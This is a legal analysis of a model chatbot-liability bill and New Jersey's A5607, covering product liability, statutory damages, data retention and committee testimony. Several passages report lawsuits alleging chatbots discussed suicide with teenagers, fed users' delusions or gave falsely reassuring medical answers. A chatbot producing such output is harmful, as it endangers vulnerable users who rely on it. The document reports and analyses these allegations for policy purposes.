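The second sentence of Section 7 covers injuries only to users. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a California state lawsuit over her death and a federal one over his. The second sentence could support a claim over Soelberg's death but not over his mother's.

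Her side could still rely on the other two sentences. The duty in the first sentence is not limited to users, and the third brings in ordinary product liability law, which protects bystanders in some states. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

The People-First Chatbot Bill does not define "injury". A heart attack clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether months of delusions or savings lost on bad financial advice would. A court might apply the usual rule in product liability, which generally excludes purely financial losses. It would have little reason to apply the June definition of "covered harm", because the bill uses that term in Section 4 but uses "injury" in Section 7.

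The model bill also does not say whether a chatbot must be defective for liability to apply. The second sentence of its liability provision closely resembles Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American law that Florida and many other states have followed. Section 402A also imposes liability on a seller who took every care and had no contract with the injured person, but only if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The model bill has no equivalent phrase.

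Read literally, the second sentence goes further than ordinary strict liability, which requires a defect. If a chatbot correctly told Ruth that her symptoms could be serious, and she panicked and fell down the stairs, she could argue that its use had caused her injury. A provider would reply that "The People-First Chatbot Bill" compares chatbots to faulty airbags and to chargers that catch fire, which are defective products.

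The third sentence doesn't settle whether the second requires a defect. If the second makes providers liable without one, users hardly need the third, but if it does require a defect, it adds little to the product liability law that the third brings in. A legislator could remove the uncertainty by adding a few words to specify either reading. Whether liability without fault suits AI is a separate dispute, which Illinois H.B. 5044 made public.

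Where liability requires a defect, state law determines how to prove one. California has two tests, according to SCOCAblog. A product is defective under the consumer expectations test if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the other test if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, rely on the consumer expectations test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

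On any reading, the plaintiff must prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of a suicide case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the Raines, said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

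The model bill would leave that defence intact. It creates no presumption that the chatbot was to blame, and Section 6 preserves every "defense available at law", which could include an argument that the user was partly at fault. Ruth would also have to show that she would have gone to hospital in time if the chatbot had given her a better answer, even under a law that removed every dispute about care and product status. In Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, lawyers at Arnold & Porter wrote in January 2026 that "causation and proof remain central" to lawsuits over AI.

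### How *Garcia* treated a chatbot as a product

The third sentence of Section 7 declares that chatbots are products in product liability actions. This could prevent disputes like the one in *Garcia*, where Character Technologies and its co-defendants said that Character.AI was a service, and Megan Garcia replied that it had features of both a service and a product.

In its order of 21 May 2025, the court noted that judges generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But it also considered cases in which the plaintiffs blamed the app itself. In one, a plaintiff struck by a Lyft driver alleged that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The Florida trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app, not in any idea it expressed.

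Garcia objected both to what the characters had said about sex and suicide and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. It held that Character.AI was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

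That line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because what it writes results from how its developer built it. If Ruth sued over the reassuring answer about her heart, the provider would argue that the answer was expression. She would have to trace it to a design choice, such as the lack of a safeguard that urges people with a family history of heart disease to see a doctor. The model bill's sentence doesn't make this distinction, so it would give her broader grounds to sue than *Garcia* did.

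The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. The court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the question open. If a higher court decided that chatbots' outputs are protected speech, a state law could not remove that constitutional protection by calling chatbots products.

### Where the cases stand

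*Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the allegations were true. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The judge then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Early settlements can compensate families but leave no verdict on whether the app was defective or caused a death.

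Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is trying to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. An insolvent company may be unable to pay damages, and the model bill does not require providers to carry insurance. But the bill defines "provider" broadly, which would at least give injured users other companies to sue.

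Lawyers disagree about how far *Garcia* reaches. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says *Garcia* confirms that courts are extending a design-based analysis from social media to chatbots. The Arnold & Porter lawyers wrote more cautiously that courts had not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI. Their description fits better, because *Garcia* is a single early ruling.

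Other judges may not follow, since courts in the social media cases have disagreed about how product law applies. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs' product liability claims did not reach the jury because the judge had decided that social media platforms are not products. The judge wrote that applying product law to them would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". In a case against Snap over fentanyl deaths, another California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, the court considered whether each feature resembled a product instead of classifying whole platforms.

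The March verdict also shows that plaintiffs can win without product status if they can prove carelessness, so the product clause would matter most to plaintiffs who can't prove it.

Several pending cases could produce rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product. The California Superior Court's coordination order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), groups the Raines' suit with others, and a ruling on the question there could affect all of them. In April the federal judge in the Soelberg case refused to pause it for the state proceedings, but that decision did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company denies ChatGPT is a product, "much less a defective one".

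A state that enacted the model bill would not have to wait for these decisions, but it would still have to fit the clause into its existing law, particularly if, like New Jersey, it has a product liability statute.

### Who can sue, and for what

Section 8 lets the attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality sue over any violation of the bill. They can ask a court to stop the practice, order compliance, and award damages, restitution or civil penalties on behalf of residents, along with legal costs. The model bill sets no amount for civil penalties, so a state would need to add one or rely on another statute.

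Users can sue on their own behalf over violations of Section 2, on data, and Section 3, on disclosure. The court may award statutory damages, order the provider to change its conduct, and make it pay the user's legal costs. The court may also award punitive damages for violations that are "reckless and knowing". Read literally, the phrase requires both, although the intent may have been to require only one.

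Section 8 lists the violations over which users can sue, and Section 7 isn't among them. A provider might argue that users can't sue under Section 7, but that section makes the provider "liable" for a user's injury, which would mean little if the user could not go to court. Ruth's damages for a heart attack would depend on her actual losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. If she died, the state's wrongful death law would determine which relatives could sue.

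### A worked example of statutory damages

Suppose that Ruth's provider trains a model on her chats without consent, uses them to choose an advertisement, and sells her chat log. It also fails to show her 20 of the hourly notices that she is talking to a chatbot. Section 2 carries $5,000 for each violation, while Section 3 carries $5,000 in total however many violations there are:

- Three data violations: 3 × $5,000 = $15,000
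- Twenty missed notices: $5,000
- Total: $20,000

If Ruth could prove that the data violations had cost her $18,000, she could recover that amount instead of the $15,000, for a total of $23,000. The attorney general would raise the statutory amounts each year with inflation.

Without the limit on Section 3, the provider would owe $100,000 for the missed notices alone. But the same limit applies to false claims of professional expertise, so if a chatbot told Ruth every day for a year that it was a cardiologist, the provider would owe $5,000, unless she could prove a larger loss.

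Section 2 has no such limit, and the bill does not explain how to count violations. Training on 40 of Ruth's conversations might be one violation or 40, a difference between $5,000 and $200,000. Small businesses could face large claims too. If the furniture shop forgot to publish its data security programme and 400 customers had used its chatbot, they could seek $5,000 each, or $2 million in total. A judge would have some discretion, because the bill says the court "may" award these sums. New Jersey's legislators set their own penalties in A5607.

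### Why the bill calls a violation an "injury in fact"

Section 8 declares that any violation of Section 2 or 3 is an "injury in fact" to a user. The phrase comes from the law of standing, which determines who may sue. A federal court will hear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm, and a company that secretly trains on someone's chats can argue that the person lost nothing.

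The model bill lets a user "injured by" a violation sue, and it declares that the violation is itself an injury. Without that declaration, a judge might read "injured by" to require proof of some further harm, such as distress or lost money.

The declaration would matter most in state courts, which have their own rules on standing, often looser than the federal ones. It could not bind a federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court ruled that those whose reports the bureau had never sent to a third party could not sue for damages, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. The court held that a legislature can create a legal right, but judges must decide for themselves whether violating it caused a concrete harm.

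Ruth would have a good argument in federal court if her provider had sold her chat log, because courts have long treated the disclosure of private information as a harm. She would have a harder time arguing that missed notices harmed her if she had always known she was talking to a machine. A provider from another state can sometimes move a large case to federal court. If the federal judge found that the plaintiff lacked standing, the case would normally return to state court, where the declaration could help her.

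Neither the declaration nor the statutory damages clause covers Section 4. If a provider skipped its risk assessment, or left a dangerous feature on for a 15-year-old, the family could not claim $5,000 for the breach itself and would have to rely on a public official to enforce the rule. If the child was injured, the family could sue under Section 7. In many states they could also argue negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can establish a lack of reasonable care. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that four of the eight ChatGPT cases in the coordination motion already include negligence per se claims based on other laws.

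## What A5607 takes from the model, changes and leaves out

New Jersey's A5607 keeps most of the model bill, and its wording appears to come from the January text. Its sponsors made three main changes. They cut the time a provider may keep chats to two years, wrote their own penalties, and narrowed the duty to prevent injury so that it covers only people who use the chatbot.

New Jersey bills end with an official statement of what they would do, and Pizarro (2026) reprinted the one for A5607 in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*. The statement is a summary, so it may omit provisions that are in the bill. For example, it leaves out liability even when reasonable care was taken and the ban on presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice, but Giella reports that A5607 contains both.

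| Provision | January text | June text | A5607, from the statement and Giella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data from outside the chat | Only for an express request, with consent | Same | Same |
| Using chats for advertising | Banned | Same | Restricted |
| Training on chats | Adults must consent; banned for minors | Same | Restricted; no retaliation against users who refuse |
| Children's data | Parental consent below 13 or 18 | Same | Restricted; age not given |
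| Profiling | Limits on classifying personality and behaviour | Limits on classifying emotions and vulnerabilities | Limits on classifying personality or behaviour |
| Selling chat logs | Banned | Same | Banned |
| Keeping chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| What users can obtain | Chat logs | Chat logs and personal data | Chat logs |
| Data security programme | Required | Same | Required |
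| Wiretap warrant for chats | Required | Same | Not in either account |
| Posing as a professional | Banned | Same | Banned |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start, hourly and on request | Same | Not in either account |
| Risk assessment | Monthly, for risks of harm | No set frequency, for named harms | Monthly, for risks of harm |
| Reducing risks | As the attorney general's rules require | Disable dangerous features for minors | As the attorney general's rules require |
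| Duty to prevent injury | Covers any injury | Same | Covers injury to a user |
| Liability despite reasonable care | Yes | Same | Yes |
| Chatbots count as products | Yes | Same | Yes |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general, district attorneys and municipalities; no set penalty | Same | Attorney general; $5,000 per violation |
| Damages for users | $5,000 per data violation; $5,000 in total for disclosure | Same | $5,000 per violation |
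| Punitive damages | For reckless and knowing violations | Same | Not in either account |

In both model texts and in A5607, a user whose actual losses exceed the fixed sum can recover those losses instead.

### Which version New Jersey used

A5607 came four months after the June revision, but several details in its statement match only the January text. The statement describes a limit on using classifications of a user's "personality or behavioral characteristics", a phrase Winters and colleagues used in January and removed in June. It also requires monthly assessments for "risks of harm to users", another January phrase, and omits the June list of covered harms, emotional dependence and compulsive usage.

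Two smaller details also point to the January text. Providers would have to publish information about their chatbots, as in January, whereas the June text would require information about the risk assessment. Users would have access to their chat logs but apparently not to other personal data. Summarising could explain either detail, but it is unlikely to explain the monthly deadline, which is not in the June text, and nothing in the statement matches the June text alone.

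How the January text reached New Jersey is less certain. The sponsors may have asked for a draft before June, or their drafters may have started from a version already introduced in another state. Neither model text contains the two-year limit on keeping chats, so somebody changed the language between the model and A5607.

Because A5607 follows the model's earlier text, New Jersey would get the broader limits on profiling that were later dropped from the model. A provider could not label Ruth an impulsive shopper unless it needed the label for something she had asked for. But if a provider broke that rule, she would have no clear right to see the label, because the right to obtain inferences was added in the June text.

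### Two years for chat logs

Going by the companies' 2025 policies, the shorter limit would rule out Anthropic's five-year retention period for users who permit training and Google's three-year period for chats that human reviewers have read. It would also require OpenAI and Meta to set a fixed limit.

Deleting old chats protects people from leaks and from uses they did not expect, but the statement's only exception is for retention that the law requires. If someone used a chatbot as a diary, the provider would have to delete the entries after two years even if the user wanted to keep them. The model bill has the same gap, but it matters less when the limit is five or ten years. An exception for chats that a user expressly asks to keep would fix this.

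The limit could also make providers delete evidence. New Jersey generally gives an injured adult two years to sue, and gives someone injured as a child until their twentieth birthday. If a chatbot encouraged a 13-year-old to harm herself, the provider would have to delete those messages by the time she was 15, but she could sue until she turned 20. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and the exception for legally required retention should cover that duty. But the provider may not know that she was hurt. Her family could download the chats before they were deleted, if they knew about them.

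The model gives users access to logs that a provider "has retained in a portable and readily usable format", so a provider could argue that it owes nothing if it stores chats in some other format. According to the statement, A5607 would require providers to retain logs in a portable format and make them available, which would remove that excuse. But a duty to retain logs, read literally, might stop a provider from offering private chats that it deletes immediately. The sponsors probably meant only that any log a provider keeps must be portable, and the bill should make that clear.

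Giella reports restrictions in A5607 on the use of children's data but does not give the age for parental consent, which remains unknown. That age is important because it largely determines how much pressure providers face to estimate users' ages.

### Risks to adults and minors

A5607 follows the January text and keeps a protection that was later removed from the model. The statement requires providers to reduce "any risks of harm" in line with the attorney general's rules. This duty is not limited to minors, so the attorney general could require changes to a feature that makes adults emotionally dependent.

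Minors might be less protected, because the statement does not mention the June duty to disable dangerous features for users under 18. The attorney general could create a similar duty by regulation, using the June definitions. But the governor appoints New Jersey's attorney general, and a later appointee could weaken that duty. A duty in the statute would be harder to remove.

The furniture shop would also have to assess its delivery chatbot every month. The attorney general could require much less of a shop than of OpenAI, but the statement describes no exemption for small businesses or low-risk chatbots. The June text sets no frequency, so it would give the attorney general more room to adjust the assessment requirements to a chatbot's risk.

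### Provisions that remain unclear

The hourly notice that a chatbot is not human does not appear in the statement, in Giella's account or in EPIC's announcement of the committee vote. It may have been left out because legislators were already considering a separate bill on the subject. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732* (2026), introduced in March, would require operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Assemblywoman Marisa Sweeney sponsors both bills. A law on companions would not necessarily cover the furniture shop's chatbot or a general-purpose assistant, so it would not fully replace the model's notice.

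The model would require police to get a wiretap warrant even for stored chats, which would be a substantial change if A5607 includes it. In *Facebook v. State* (2023), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that investigators needed a wiretap order to make Facebook hand over a user's new messages every 15 minutes. For messages a company has already stored, they can generally use a communications data warrant, which is closer to an ordinary search warrant. Without the model's rule, police could probably keep using this easier warrant to get a user's past chats.

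New Jersey's general law on punitive damages would matter if A5607 has no clause of its own on them. The law requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice or with wanton and willful disregard for others. Someone injured by a chatbot could try to meet that test. A user who had suffered only a privacy violation would have a weaker claim, because the law requires an award of compensatory damages first. It usually limits punitive damages to $350,000 or five times the compensatory damages, whichever is greater.

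The statement mentions lawsuits by the attorney general and by users, but not by local governments. The drafters would have had to change the model's list in any case, because New Jersey has county prosecutors rather than district attorneys. If they also removed municipalities, a city whose residents had complained about a chatbot would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

The bill's geographic reach is also uncertain, as Pizarro reports. The model defines a user as any natural person and does not require them to live in the state that enacts it. If New Jersey copied that definition, a Pennsylvania resident might try to sue under A5607 over a chat that had no connection with New Jersey. Courts would probably resist that reading, since they generally assume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, but limiting the definition to New Jersey residents would avoid the dispute.

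Neither the statement nor Giella says when A5607 would take effect, and the model has no clause on timing. A New Jersey law that sets no date takes effect on the first July 4 after its enactment. Most bills set their own date, often a few months after the governor signs. Before A5607 took effect, providers would need time to rebuild their advertising and retention systems, and the attorney general would need time to write the rules on risk.

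### A duty that covers only users

The model bill requires providers to ensure that the use of a chatbot "does not cause injury". Both Giella's quotation from A5607 and the official statement add the words "to a user", which removes one of the model's protections for people who are not users.

Under the model, the family of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after using ChatGPT, could argue that OpenAI had breached its duty to prevent injury. A5607 would not allow that argument because she was not the user. The model's separate rule, which makes companies liable even when they took reasonable care, also covers only users. Her family would have to rely on the clause that classifies chatbots as products and on New Jersey's existing product liability law, which can protect bystanders as well as users.

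The sponsors may have wanted to exclude bystanders, or the drafters may have been matching the wording of the two liability rules. If the change was unintended, they could reverse it by deleting three words.

### What New Jersey's product liability law requires

New Jersey's 1987 Product Liability Act does not define "product", which has made claims about software difficult. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over the killing of her son, allegedly by a man whom a court had released before trial. She claimed that the scoring system New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant was defective. A federal appeals court rejected her product liability claim, reasoning that the system was neither tangible nor commercially distributed, and that information and recommendations are not products.

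A chatbot company could use the ruling's reasoning to argue that its product is only information, although the ruling is not binding precedent and a commercial chatbot differs from a public scoring system. A5607 would defeat that argument by declaring chatbots to be products. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* says the bill would "expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims".

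Product status would not win the case for an injured user. Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer or seller is liable *only if* the plaintiff proves that the product was not reasonably fit, suitable or safe for its intended purpose. The plaintiff must also show that this was for one of the following reasons:

- The product departed from the manufacturer's specifications or performance standards, or from otherwise identical units.
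- It lacked adequate warnings or instructions.
- Its design was defective.

Suppose again that Ruth's chatbot tells her that her racing heart is only anxiety, and she stays at home and has a heart attack. If the provider's own standards required the chatbot to recommend urgent care for someone with her symptoms and family history, she could argue that it had departed from them. Lawyers normally use this argument for physical flaws such as a cracked ladder rail. Every copy of the chatbot might have given her the same answer, and the provider would then say that her real complaint was about the design.

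To prove that the design was defective, she would usually have to show that the provider could have used a safer, practical design. Her expert might propose a safeguard that recognises possible heart symptoms and urges the user to get help. The act gives the provider a defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The provider might argue that this safeguard would send thousands of anxious but healthy people to hospital.

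A claim about warnings would make the provider's care relevant again. The act defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given in similar circumstances. The provider could point out that it warns users under every answer that the chatbot makes mistakes and that they should see a doctor. Ruth would reply that a general warning is not enough when the answer above it tells her not to worry.

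The act also helps clarify what counts as an injury, which the model leaves open. Its definition of harm includes physical injury, damage to other property, mental anguish and emotional harm. Someone who suffered months of delusions would therefore have some support for a claim, though the provider might argue that emotional harm without physical injury is not enough. Someone who lost savings by following a chatbot's investment advice would not normally have a product liability claim.

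### Whether A5607 would override the existing law

According to Giella, a provider could be liable under A5607 even if it had exercised all reasonable care. The bill might create a new kind of liability that doesn't require a defect, or it might simply place chatbots under the Product Liability Act and all its requirements.

The first reading has some support. Courts often let a newer, more specific law prevail, and A5607 would be the newer law and deals specifically with chatbots. A provider's duty to *ensure* that its chatbot injures no user would also add very little if users still had to prove everything the older act requires.

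The second reading seems more likely to succeed. The older act covers nearly any claim for harm caused by a product, whatever the legal theory, and its main exception is for broken express promises. Once chatbots were products, a claim under A5607 could fall under the older act and be limited by its words "only if". Courts also try to read two laws together before deciding that the newer one repealed part of the older one without saying so. On this reading, having acted carefully would not by itself be a defence for the provider, but the user would still have to prove a defect.

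If A5607 became law, its product clause could prevent people in New Jersey from suing over a chatbot for negligence and require them to prove a defect instead. New Jersey courts generally don't allow a separate negligence claim over harm from a product, because the Product Liability Act replaces it. In California, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent after the judge had decided that their platforms were not products.

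The model has a clause preserving people's other legal claims, which a plaintiff could cite if A5607 includes it. The provider would answer that the older Product Liability Act, not A5607, had removed the negligence claim. The legislature could prevent this dispute by stating whether the new liability applies despite that act and whether negligence claims survive.

Another bill before the New Jersey Legislature, the *GAI Accountability Act* (A5090), would penalise generative AI companies that failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but a company could defend itself by proving that it had used "reasonable efforts". The penalty would be $20,000 per violation, four times the amount in A5607, and only the attorney general could enforce the bill. If both bills passed, evidence of good safety work could protect a company from the A5090 penalty and still fail to protect it from an injured user's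 lawsuit under A5607.

### The shop that did not build the chatbot

Giella reports that A5607, like the model, would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or otherwise make them available. This conflicts with another part of the Product Liability Act, which lets many sellers leave a strict liability case by correctly identifying the manufacturer.

If the furniture shop's rented chatbot gave dangerous advice about a bookcase, the shop could try to leave the case by naming the software firm. It would have to stay in if it had exercised significant control over the design, or if it knew or should have known about the defect. A shop that wrote the chatbot's instructions about wall fixings might well have exercised that control, while a shop that changed only the logo on a standard chatbot probably would not have.

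The seller may also have to stay in the case if the manufacturer is bankrupt and the plaintiff can't recover damages from it. This could matter to people with claims against Character Technologies, which filed for bankruptcy in October. They might pursue a company that distributed its app, though they would first have to show that the company was a seller under the act. If A5607 overrode the older act, the plaintiff would not need these exceptions, and the seller could be liable for a chatbot it didn't design or understand.

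### Ruth's damages under New Jersey's formula

Under the statement, a user who wins a lawsuit is entitled to the greater of actual damages or $5,000 for each violation, plus reasonable legal fees and court costs. The statement does not mention the model's $5,000 total limit for disclosure violations. Giella's summary lists only actual damages, fees and costs for users, but the statement is official and more detailed.

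In the earlier example, Ruth's provider trains on her chats without consent, uses them to choose an advertisement, sells her chat log and fails to give her 20 hourly notices. What she could recover in New Jersey depends on whether A5607 includes the notice requirement and lets users sue over violations of it.

| | Model bill | A5607 without an hourly notice | A5607 with an hourly notice and no limit |
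|---|---|---|---|
| Three data violations | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Twenty missed notices | $5,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total for Ruth | $20,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| Possible civil penalty, paid to the state | No set amount | $15,000 | $115,000 |

If A5607 has the model's limit but the statement omits it, Ruth would receive $20,000, as under the model. In the version with no hourly notice, she would recover $18,000 instead of $15,000 if she could prove that the data violations had cost her that much. In the version with notices and no limit, the same proof might make no difference, because $115,000 is already far more than her loss.

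The highest figure is the least likely, because the statement gives the right to sue to a user who "has been harmed". The New Jersey Supreme Court considered similar language in *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018). Furniture sellers had used contracts with terms that state rules prohibited, and a consumer law offered $100 or actual damages to any "aggrieved" consumer. The court decided that a customer was not aggrieved unless the unlawful terms had caused some harm, though not necessarily financial harm.

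If a court applied that reasoning to A5607 and Ruth had always known she was talking to a machine, she could recover nothing for the missed notices. She would have a much better claim over the sale of her chats, since the loss of her privacy could count as harm. The model avoids this problem by declaring that every data or disclosure violation is itself an injury. If A5607 omits that declaration, many users might be unable to claim the $5,000.

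The furniture shop's liability for forgetting to publish its security programme would depend on the same question. Under the model, 400 customers could seek $2 million between them. In New Jersey, the shop could reply that none of them had read the programme or suffered from its absence. But customers who did show harm might have a stronger right to the money in New Jersey, because the New Jersey statement describes a successful user as "entitled" to statutory damages, while the model lets a judge decide whether to award them.

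The civil penalty is separate from what users receive, and its effect depends heavily on how courts count violations. A provider that skipped its monthly risk assessment for a year might owe $60,000, or $5,000 for each of the 12 missed assessments. That would be a serious expense for the shop but trivial for OpenAI, so the attorney general would need a court order to make a large company comply. If that company sold the chats of 10,000 people, and a court counted each sale as one violation, the penalty would be $50 million.

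Users could claim another $50 million over the same sales. A critic named Christie warns that the statutory damages create "outsized litigation exposure", according to Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, which cites the *ABA Journal*. Most of that exposure comes from the model bill, which allows $5,000 for each data violation with no limit on the total. If A5607 omits the model's limit on disclosure claims, its sponsors could restore it without reducing what users can recover when a company sells their chats.

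## A5607 in committee: testimony, votes and objections

Three Democrats, Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen, introduced A5607 in the Assembly on 5 October 2026, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. The Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which Danielsen chairs, advanced the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. The bill went to the Appropriations Committee the same day.

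Pizarro quotes Danielsen as saying at the hearing that the bill "takes all reasonable care to protect" chatbot users. Under A5607, reasonable care would not excuse a provider whose chatbot injured a user, though his wording is easy to misread as describing the bill's liability standard.

### EPIC's case for the bill

Kara Williams, counsel at EPIC, testified in support of A5607. According to EPIC, she told the committee that the bill would limit providers' ability to "continue exploiting users' personal data" and called its liability rules "equally important".

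EPIC also submitted written testimony. According to Giella, EPIC wrote that one-third of adults had used chatbots, and it blamed chatbots for suicide, self-harm, violence against others, sexual exploitation, financial scams, damage to reputations, and mental health problems including anxiety, depression, unhealthy attachment and "AI psychosis".

The one-third figure probably comes from a Pew Research Center survey of early 2025, in which 34% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. If so, it was more than a year old and covered only one chatbot. It was almost certainly too low for New Jersey, where a 2025 Rutgers University study found that 57% of residents had used ChatGPT. A higher figure would have helped EPIC's argument, since it would mean the bill protects more people.

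The list of harms is harder to trace to particular evidence. EPIC's warning that the harms "will only grow" because chatbots are "almost entirely unregulated" repeats almost word for word its March testimony to Maryland legislators about H.B. 952. The Maryland testimony cites a June 2025 *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions and conspiracy theories. Such reporting can show that a harm occurs but not how often, and the passages Giella quotes from the New Jersey testimony give no rates either.

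A5607 would also address some of these harms much better than others. It fits suicide, self-harm and mental illness best, because the injured person is the user. It is weaker than the model bill on violence against others, because the New Jersey sponsors limited the duty to preventing injury to users. Product liability law probably does not cover the purely financial losses of a scam victim. Someone whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal might never have used it, and would do better to sue for defamation.

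### The consumer groups

Beverly Brown Ruggia spoke for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, a consumer advocacy group. She called A5607 "the right approach" and said chatbots affect people of all ages, straightforward rules could make them safer, and the state could not rely on technology executives' promises. She also urged legislators to act now rather than wait and correct the mistake later.

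Her point about promises is good, at least on privacy. Anthropic dropped its opt-in rule for training in 2025, and OpenAI can rewrite its advertising policy at any time. A statute would make such protections harder to withdraw. But not every rule in A5607 is necessarily the right one, and some committee members had doubts.

### The committee's doubters

Antwan McClellan, a Republican, cast the only vote against the bill. Pizarro does not say why. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, abstained after comparing people who want to restrict AI to cavemen who had not discovered fire and were now trying to stamp it out.

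Kanitra complains about attitudes to technology but does not identify a provision he would change. A5607 would not ban any chatbot, but it would apply many of the same rules to a furniture shop's delivery assistant as to ChatGPT. A legislator who thinks the state is overreacting could reasonably begin by objecting to that.

Carol Murphy, a Democrat, admitted to "certain reservations" but voted yes, "for now" in Pizarro's words. Her vote may matter more than Kanitra's abstention as the bill moves on. Democrats control both chambers and can pass A5607 without Republican help, but they may have to amend it to keep members like Murphy. The committee vote gives little sign of the cross-party appeal that EPIC claims for the model bill, though two Republicans on one committee are a small sample.

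### Whose chats the bill would cover

Pizarro reports that the committee left the bill's geographic scope unclear. People in other states might try to sue under A5607, and the gap would also create practical problems for providers.

Suppose Ruth lives in Trenton and works in Philadelphia. If A5607 protects New Jersey residents, it covers her chats at work, but the provider needs to know where she lives. If it protects people who are in New Jersey when they chat, the provider has to track her location, and she loses the bill's protection when she enters Pennsylvania, even in the middle of a conversation. Most providers would probably rely on a billing address or apply the New Jersey rules to everyone.

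Most large AI companies are based outside New Jersey, but that alone should not defeat the bill. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were outside it. New Jersey would have a stronger legal position if A5607 expressly covered only chatbots offered to people in the state. Defining a user as a New Jersey resident, and letting providers rely on the address a user gives, would settle most of the uncertainty without location tracking.

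### Does liability cost users their privacy?

EPIC presents A5607 as a privacy bill. The title of Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* suggests that the bill could instead harm privacy, which is plausible.

A company that is liable for injuries no matter how careful it was has a strong reason to watch for them. It might scan every conversation for signs of a crisis, have staff read the ones its software flags, and keep records to defend itself in court. The monthly risk assessments also encourage monitoring, because a provider can hardly assess whether its chatbot endangers users without examining what it tells them. If Ruth wrote that she was too frightened to sleep, an employee might read her message.

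But A5607 would bar the provider from selling the message, and would limit how it could keep the message or use it for advertising and training. Providers already store chats, and some analyse them for safety or advertising. For users of advertising-funded chatbots, the bill would probably mean more safety monitoring and less commercial use of their messages. Users of a service that keeps almost nothing could lose more privacy, because its provider might start keeping records to defend itself against lawsuits.

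How serious the drawback is depends partly on whether A5607 keeps the model bill's wiretap warrant rule. Without that rule, police could more easily obtain conversations that a company had flagged and stored for safety reasons.

The other detail is the limit on profiling, from which the model bill exempts data processing for a user's safety. The statement on A5607 mentions no such exception. Without one, a provider that labelled Ruth as suicidal might owe $5,000 for using a classification of her behaviour, and if it ignored the signs it might be liable for her death. No company should face that choice. The sponsors could permit safety monitoring, forbid any other use of the results, and require providers to delete them well before two years have passed.

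### What business groups said

Pizarro, EPIC and Giella report no industry testimony on A5607. NetChoice has argued against strict liability for AI, but its argument concerned Illinois H.B. 5044. The nearest thing to an industry response in New Jersey came at a hearing on three other AI bills, held the same day as the A5607 vote. Seewald (2026), in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, reports that Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association warned of heavy costs for small and medium-sized AI companies.

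Ramirez objected most to A5275, which would require some AI developers to make disclosures to the state attorney general. He said separate state rules cause problems for products that cross state lines, and that companies might not offer some of them in New Jersey. His association prefers a single federal framework.

His point about costs applies at least as well to A5607, though he was not discussing that bill. A5275 is aimed at developers, but A5607 would also cover a shop that rents its chatbot and has no engineers to carry out a monthly risk assessment. Exempting small businesses with low-risk chatbots from the monthly schedule would answer much of this objection.

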